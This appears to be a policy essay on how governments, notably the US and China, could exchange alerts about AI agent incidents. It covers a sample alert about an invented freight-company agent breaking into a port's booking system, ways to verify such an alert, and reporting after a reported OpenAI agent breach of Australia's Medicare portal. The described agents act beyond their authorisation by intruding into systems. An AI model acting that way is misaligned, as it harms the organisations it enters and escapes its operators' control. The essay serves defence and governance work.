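Karson and Koh favour a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, so neither government would give up much by joining. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly proposes running the wider dialogue as a regular exchange between technical experts instead of a negotiation.

China might still demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, because then neither gains by delaying the channel to win concessions on other issues. They cite Xi's repeated calls for systems to warn of technological risks and Washington's alarm over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, as signs of this.

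Ruhl prefers a written agreement like the one on nuclear accidents that Washington and Moscow signed in 1971. It could also require advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. The argument for binding rules is that staff can send required messages without asking a minister, as they do at the risk reduction centres. But compliance would be harder to verify than it is for missile launches, which satellites can detect, because a government can't easily tell when its rival has failed to report a runaway agent. China-US Focus considers a formal treaty unlikely soon, and says unilateral statements would also be hard to verify.

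A compromise would be to make the procedure binding but let each side decide whether to send an alert. Each side would promise to test the line every day and acknowledge every message within an hour, and the other could easily see whether it did. Advance notice of training runs should probably wait, because it would reveal how far each country's companies have progressed.

#### Accidents only, or attacks too

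Karson and Koh would use the channel for malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders. They would exclude hostile acts that investigators have attributed to a state, because the channel might otherwise be used mostly for accusations, like the American warning to Moscow in 2016. Sisson's list is broader and has separate categories for accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

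Chinese scholars mostly favour a limited list too. Xiao wants cooperation on narrow issues where both countries clearly face the same risk, including communication about AI incidents, and calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Her colleague Sun Chenghao says the two countries should jointly assess cross-border risks, including loss of control over AI agents. Their centre, Tsinghua CISS, sees misuse by non-state actors as the most promising place to start, which is close to what Bessent described in May.

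In the first hours of an intrusion, nobody knows whether a state is behind it. A rule that excluded attacks by states and allowed alerts only about accidents would therefore force the sender to finish its investigation first. It would be better to accept an alert about any intrusion whose sponsor is unknown and move the case to ordinary diplomacy if the evidence later points to a government. Karson and Koh leave room for this by limiting the channel to technical facts and excluding arguments about responsibility.

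### An example alert

Suppose the freight company and the developer are American, the port is Chinese and the rented machine is in a third country. The developer notices the break-in after a few hours and reports it to the US government, whose duty officer sends this message to Beijing. All details are invented, and times are in UTC.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reference | First alert, 09:40 on 3 March; next update by 13:40 |
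| Known | An agent that a private American company uses to collect shipping prices entered the port's booking system without permission at 03:15 and copied about 900 records |
| Not yet known | Whether the company's other agents entered other ports, and whether the company gave any instruction to break in; it denies this |
| Systems affected | The booking system and two staff accounts; no sign of access to cranes or ship traffic control |
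| Technical details | The internet addresses that the agent used, and the times of its first and last requests |
| Stopped | The developer cut off all forty of the company's agents at 08:50, and the host froze the rented machine at 09:20 |
| Help requested | Close the two accounts, keep all logs from 03:00, report any further activity from these addresses, and name a technical contact at the port |
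| Withheld | The company's name, the agent's full log, and how the developer detected the break-in |
| Seal | A hash of the agent's log |

The message doesn't include an explanation of the flaw that let the agent in. The developer would explain the flaw directly to the port's technical contact, who needs the explanation to repair the system.

The alert's line on what is not yet known is perhaps its most important. OpenAI was slow to warn Australia partly because it waited for more facts. If the alert separates facts from open questions, the sender can correct it four hours later without appearing to have lied.

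### How Beijing could check the alert

Chinese officials would first confirm that the message came from the US government, which the line's encryption keys should let them do. They would then ask the port to compare the times, addresses and accounts with its own records. A match would show that the sender knows about the break-in, but an attacker would know the same details.

What happens afterwards is better evidence. If the agents have stopped, the listed addresses and the two stolen accounts should show no further activity. The port should also look for other accounts and addresses, and officials should warn other ports to do the same. If the same intruder turns up in a naval supply system not listed in the alert, officials should trust the rest of the alert much less.

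The host in the third country is a source outside American control. That country's government could ask the host to confirm that a freight company rented the machine and that the machine went offline at 09:20. This would take longer, and China might doubt the answer if the country is an American ally.

The hash lets the developer keep its log private but prevents it from changing the log later without being detected. The developer adds a random number to each entry, hashes each one separately, and puts a single hash of the list of hashes in the alert. Without the random numbers, Chinese analysts could guess a short entry and test whether its hash matched. If the United States later wants to show what the freight company told its agent to do, it hands over that entry, its random number and the list of hashes. Chinese analysts can then confirm that nobody changed the entry after the alert went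 out, but not that the entry was true to begin with.

The two governments could practise all of this with an imaginary incident. Xiao has suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, and in a parallel exercise neither side would have to show the other its real systems.

### Objections

#### An alert as cover for an attack

A government that had launched an attack could send the same message to gain time. If Beijing reported that an agent had entered an American power company's systems by accident, American officials would certainly think of this, and few would simply accept the report. China-US Focus cites the then head of US Cyber Command as saying that hacking groups linked to China, such as Volt Typhoon, were preparing ways to disrupt foreign military intervention in a conflict involving China.

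They wouldn't have to. Suppose Chinese officials in the port case start with a 30% suspicion that the break-in is an American operation. If an attacker and an honest government are equally likely to send an alert, receiving one leaves the figure at 30%. Now suppose that the checks come out clean in 90% of accidents but only 20% of attacks, because an attacker usually wants to keep some access. After clean checks, the probability of an attack is

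(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. These inputs are invented, and a patient attacker might pass the checks more often. But the calculation shows why the alert should contain things that the recipient can test.

It also helps if every action the sender requests would benefit the recipient even if the sender were lying. Closing the two accounts and saving the logs would help the port respond to either an accident or an attack. The sender should never ask the recipient to leave an intruder alone or reconnect a system. The remaining danger is that the alert distracts the port, which might close the two listed accounts and overlook a third.

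Xiao warns of the opposite mistake, in which one country takes a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Without an alert, Chinese officials would have to judge the break-in only by what they could see, which at first would be an American agent copying a Chinese port's records.

#### Leaked secrets

Like a company's incident report, an alert can reveal secrets. The most sensitive secret is probably an unrepaired flaw, because a flaw in one port's booking system may exist in hundreds of others. Sending the details to the port instead of the government offers limited protection, because Chinese rules have required makers of network products since 2021 to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The US government also sometimes keeps flaws secret for its own use.

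The recipient also takes a risk. If China confirms that the agent got in, it reveals something about the port's defences to Washington. China could therefore acknowledge the message without saying whether the facts are right.

Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that any cooperation was harder because China was close enough behind in AI to believe it could catch up. He still thought that talks could build confidence.

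Chinese experts worry instead that Washington will set the rules for sharing information and Beijing will have to answer its questions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports mutual exchange of incident reports, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into procedures that the United States defines alone (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). A fixed form with the same fields for both countries would meet most of this concern, unlike a general American right to ask follow-up questions.

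#### Silence in a political crisis

China has declined calls before, and it could decline calls on an AI line too. Karson and Koh concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks, which is partly why they want a civilian host. The Shenzhen meeting is mildly encouraging, because Xi discussed AI safety with Trump three days after the new chip restrictions. But both presidents were trying hard to maintain good relations at the time, so the meeting is weak evidence of how a channel would hold up when relations are worse.

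A written alert would work better than a phone call during a dispute, because it only has to reach someone who reads it and passes it on. In 1999 Clinton needed Jiang to come to the phone, but in the example the port can close its accounts even if the Chinese government never answers. If the government is angry enough to ignore the alert, the developer could still contact the port directly, although the port's staff might be afraid to reply.

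The channel could also make silence look more suspicious than it does now. If the Chinese port finds an American agent and no alert has arrived, Chinese officials may conclude that the US government is hiding something, when nobody has told the US government about the agent.

#### Companies that tell nobody

Neither published statement requires companies to report anything. Better communication between governments would not have shortened the 29 or more days that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach without telling anyone. It might have avoided the day and a half that OpenAI's warning email spent in a public inbox, because OpenAI could have sent the warning through an office that was on duty.

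GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* is more hopeful and counts the reporting rules in California, New York and China as common ground. But probably none of those rules would have covered the Medicare breach.

One government may also send more alerts than the other. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones published detailed information about new risks from their products, while none of the Chinese ones did. The organisation is openly critical of China, and companies may tell their governments things they don't publish. But if private reports follow the same pattern, Washington would send far more alerts than Beijing, and American politicians might ask what they were getting in return.

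Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they want to start on the channel now because it will take time to set up and waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. This seems right, since test messages and a shared form don't require new laws. Until those laws exist, both governments should treat the absence of an alert as very weak evidence that anyone is hiding something.

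Even strict reporting laws would leave out agents running on published weights, which many Chinese developers release. Bessent complained on 20 November about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the developer and Beijing may both have nothing to report. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as alerts, so the American duty officer can ask whether the attacking machines are in China and whether anyone there can switch them off.

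## Warning and coordination among other governments

An emergency line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Services Australia, because the warning about the Medicare portal had to reach Canberra. OpenAI sent that warning by email almost three months after the break-in. Other governments may also have been breached without knowing it. On 6 October Singapore's minister for digital development said that government agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised agents, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because Services Australia could have said the same before 10 September, even though the break-in had already happened.

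### Channels that already exist

Several international networks could carry a warning about an agent, although nobody built them for that purpose.

| Channel | Members | What it carries | Speed | Known role in the 2026 agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National computer emergency response teams and FIRST, their international forum | FIRST has more than 700 teams in over 100 countries, including China | Technical warnings, such as addresses to block | Minutes to days, with no binding deadline | Australia's cyber agency dealt with the Medicare breach at home; none known for FIRST |
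| UN directory of cyber contact points | Over 100 countries by 2025 | Messages between governments | No binding deadline for an answer | None known |
| EU cyber-crisis networks | The 27 member states and EU bodies | Technical reports, and assessments for senior officials | First warning from an affected company within 24 hours | None known |
| EU AI Office | Developers report to it under EU law | Reports of serious incidents | Days, under the voluntary Code | None known |
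| International network of government AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, the EU, Australia and Singapore, but not China | Testing methods and results | Months | None known |
| OECD reporting framework | Open to any government or company | A common form for describing incidents | None, because it isn't an alert line | None known |

#### Computer emergency response teams

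A computer emergency response team (CERT) helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, and most countries have a national one. The first CERT started in Pittsburgh in 1988, after the Morris worm. A year later, another worm spread through NASA's network and others, and teams in different countries struggled to coordinate. In 1990 they founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.

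In the freight case, the port would give the agent's address to C's national team, which would pass it to the team in B, and that team would contact the host. They can do this before anyone establishes who is to blame. The team in B usually can't order the host to do anything, but a host is more likely to believe its own national team than a foreign port.

The teams mark each message with a colour that shows how widely it may be shared. Red restricts the message to the named recipients. Amber lets recipients share it with people in their own organisation and clients who need to know. Green allows sharing within the security community, and clear allows publication. These markings have no legal force, so they depend on trust between teams.

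Politics can interrupt this network too, as when FIRST suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022. A larger problem for agent incidents is that its members have nothing to pass on until a victim notices the intruder or a developer reports it. FIRST already admits company teams, including Microsoft's and Google's, so AI developers' security teams could join and give the national teams someone to call.

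#### The UN directory

In 2023, UN members agreed to create a directory of government contacts, which opened in May 2024. Each government can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. UN staff check twice a year whether the contacts reply, so a wrong phone number could go unnoticed for months. By comparison, the American and Russian risk reduction centres test their link every two hours.

Only governments can look up the contacts in the directory, so it would have been no use to OpenAI. It would be useful to A once A knew about the freight agent, particularly if C were a small country with which A had little contact.

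#### The European Union

The EU has one network for technical teams and another, EU-CyCLONe, for the officials who manage large cyber crises. Under its main cybersecurity law, companies in important sectors must notify a national authority of significant incidents. If an incident concerns other member states, that authority must tell them without undue delay. If the port were in Rotterdam and the agent also threatened Antwerp, the Netherlands would have to warn Belgium, but the law wouldn't require it to warn Australia.

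These reports come from victims, while reports about the most capable general-purpose models come from developers and go to the AI Office. An official who could see both might connect an unexplained intrusion at a port with an agent missing from a developer before either company did.

#### The AI institutes and the OECD

Staff at the government AI institutes have knowledge of the models and contacts at the developers that most cyber teams lack. In 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on testing agents. But the network does research, and the institutes may not be the first to hear about an incident, even in their own countries. Australia's institute had heard nothing about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

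Just Security recommends expanding the institutes' network. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman's summary of an Australian parliamentary committee's final report, describes a more specific use for it. The committee wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the network. An evaluator with such access at OpenAI might have seen the record of the Medicare breach in August, but could have alerted the Australian government only if their contract allowed it.

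The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. The framework has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The OECD also distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. If several countries used the framework, officials could compare cases and find shared causes that no single country would notice. It suits the full report after an incident better than the first alert.

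K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said the cyber framework of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, was still a work in progress and that "a lot has to be done", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*.

### Two countries or many

A bilateral line requires only two governments to agree, and each has to protect its secrets from only one other, but the line leaves out every other country. Suppose an American developer's agent can run on a host and break into a service anywhere in the world. If the two countries on the line contain 40% of all hosts and potential victims, the line reaches the victim's government in 40% of cases. It reaches both the victim's and the host's governments in only 16%, assuming that their locations are independent. A group of thirty countries with 80% of each would reach the victim's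 government in 80% of cases and both governments in 64%. These shares are invented, but they show that a small group is worse at containment than at warning, because containment usually requires reaching the host's government as well.

Sending an alert to more governments also makes a leak more likely. If each government has a 1% chance of leaking an alert, sending it to 29 others gives about a 25% chance of at least one leak. The group could avoid most of this risk by sending each alert only to the countries involved.

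Whether two countries can agree faster than a large group depends on how much they want to. The UN talks that produced the contact directory began in 2021, almost three years before it opened, but governments from around the world adopted the convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. After their May summit, the United States and China took four months to publish one sentence each about their channel.

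One compromise is to start with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and let other countries join later. The American risk reduction centre began with a link to Moscow and later added other countries. But expansion isn't automatic, since the 1963 hotline between the American and Soviet leaders never became a shared one. Expansion would be easier if Washington and Beijing chose a form that others could adopt and agreed from the start to warn third countries. If Washington learned that an American agent on a Dutch machine had entered a Chinese port, it should tell The Hague as well as Beijing, because the Dutch authorities can give the host orders.

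Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, prefer a broader approach modelled on shipping. Large ships broadcast their identity and position, and the law of the sea obliges countries to cooperate bilaterally, regionally and internationally. For AI systems, they want unique identifiers and centralised incident reporting. They suggest two starting points for agreements between countries: the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Hiroshima process, which began in the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Both would include many countries that could be victims or hosts, but not China. The shipping comparison also has a weakness, since crews that smuggle oil switch off their transmitters.

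### Allied procedures

In an article for CEPA, Baldoni calls for the United States and its European allies to have compatible procedures for immediate containment, cross-border information sharing and the use of defensive agents. National governments would keep their legal authority, while NATO and the EU would help align the procedures.

If B and C were allies, they could agree to let C's response team ask a host in B to freeze a machine for 72 hours while lawyers prepare a formal order. Both countries would use the same request form and the same standard of evidence, so the host could act within minutes without having to decide whether a foreign port was telling the truth. Arranging to use defensive agents jointly would be much harder, because C would cause a new incident if its agent damaged a hospital's computers in B.

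An alliance also covers only its members. NATO does not include Australia, Japan or Singapore, so procedures limited to NATO and the EU would not have covered the Medicare breach.

### What international law adds

Just Security argues that governments should use voluntary norms and existing international law, which binds both allies and rivals. The law forbids states from using agents to undermine another state's sovereignty. States may have a duty of care over agents on their territory. This duty would also protect foreign companies and individuals, so the port could benefit even if it were privately owned. A state that breaks its obligations must stop doing so and repair the harm.

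The article concedes that this leaves a gap, because states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm and an agent's actions may be unpredictable. A warning narrows the gap. Once C has told A that the freight company's agents are breaking into ports, A can hardly claim that the next break-in was unforeseeable.

A duty to warn has an old precedent. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held three years later that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. By analogy, A should warn C if it knows that an agent is loose in C's systems. The analogy is imperfect, because the mines were in Albania's own waters while the agent does its damage in C. The duty would also apply only if A knew about the agent, which again depends on the companies.

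Under one of the voluntary UN norms on state behaviour in cyberspace, a state should respond to appropriate requests to stop malicious activity from its territory against another country's critical infrastructure. "Malicious" is a poor description of an accident, but governments could agree that the norm also covers AI agents that misbehave without anyone intending it. This would be much easier than negotiating a treaty.

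### When a company warns a foreign government

The quickest warning goes directly from the developer to the affected country. According to CEPA, Microsoft detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks in February 2022, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, then alerted Kyiv and sent out new protections through its security software. Microsoft was reporting someone else's attack, though, while a developer whose own agent broke in has to give a foreign government evidence against itself.

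According to CNA, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that such notices were voluntary and that they would welcome laws requiring them. The table shows what companies and governments promised or planned after the Medicare breach became public.

| Who | Commitment | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to Singapore | Alert affected agencies and organisations immediately once it is confident an incident has occurred | None | Voluntary |
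| Anthropic and Singapore | Technical exchanges on testing and incident response | None reported | Signed agreement |
| OpenAI's planned Australian expert group | Recommendations on how developers should work with governments | Due by the end of 2026 | Announced |
| Australia | Require developers of the most capable models to notify its government "rapidly" | Not yet set | Legislation planned for 2027 |

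#### A contact list

Altman acknowledged to Albanese that there were problems with OpenAI's protocols, according to *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV relaying the BBC. One problem was where to send the warning. A developer should contact both the affected service, which can close the accounts, and the national response team, which can follow up if the service doesn't answer.

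If twenty developers each arranged a contact with 190 governments, they would need 3,800 arrangements. With a shared directory, each developer and each government would publish one contact, for a total of 210. FIRST's membership list is a reasonable start, though it lacks some countries, and an email address on it may not reach anyone at night.

The list should also distinguish a warning from a report to the police. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If C wants to use criminal law to get evidence from abroad, a message to its cyber agency may not be enough to start the process.

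#### A deadline

Singapore and other countries have asked the main developers for information in real time. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied on 15 October that the company contacts an affected body immediately "when we’re confident that we’ve identified something", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Nine days earlier, Kwon had told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would notify people even when its information was incomplete. The two promises are compatible if OpenAI only needs to be confident that something happened, but notifications could be delayed again if it waits until it is confident about what happened.

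Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis first and others want to be told immediately. He supports common international standards, with each government setting its own deadline. A company can handle different deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Different reporting forms and definitions of an incident are a greater burden, because lawyers could spend the first day working out which ones apply. A short first notice in a common format, followed by the analysis, would satisfy both kinds of government.

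Australia has gone furthest towards a legal duty to report, but its plans are less definite than some headlines suggest. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report rogue models immediately. The underlying recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The government has gone further and promised legislation, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a planned regulator that could penalise companies for being slow to report. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the definition of an incident and the meaning of "rapidly" among the open questions.

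#### Protection for what the company reports

Since 2024, Australian law has limited how regulators can use information that a company voluntarily gives the national cyber agency about an attack. The parliamentary committee wants to extend this "limited use" protection to information that AI companies must report about possible unauthorised activity. Piper Alderman explains that regulators could not base a penalty on the report itself, but could investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. This seems fair, since it removes one reason for companies to stay silent without shielding them from the consequences of the break-in.

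The protection is weaker across borders. It binds Australian regulators, but if Australia forwards the report to another government, regulators there could use the report unless the two governments have agreed otherwise. The protection may also not stop lawsuits in the developer's home country. Companies will want to know where a report can go before they send it, so governments could adopt markings like those the response teams use and give them legal force.

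The affected service also has an interest in confidentiality. The Straits Times reports that when OpenAI finds a breach in its old records, it lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if it declines. This may make victims more willing to cooperate, but a neighbouring country with the same software may learn too little to check its own systems unless the national response team passes on the technical details without naming the victim.

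#### Limits of direct notice

A developer's own government may object to the developer warning a foreign organisation directly. Chinese rules from 2021, for instance, forbid giving details of unpublished flaws in network products to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer could probably still tell the port that an agent had got in and which accounts it had used, but might have to leave out how it got in.

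Australia's planned duty would apply to developers that wish to operate in Australia, so the threat of penalties would have little effect on a company with no business there. The duty also wouldn't help with an agent running on downloaded weights if its operator stays silent. The Straits Times reports that Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, told parliament that organisations can't just wait for others to tell them about a hack. If an agent has no cooperative developer, the port's own monitoring may be the only source of a warning.
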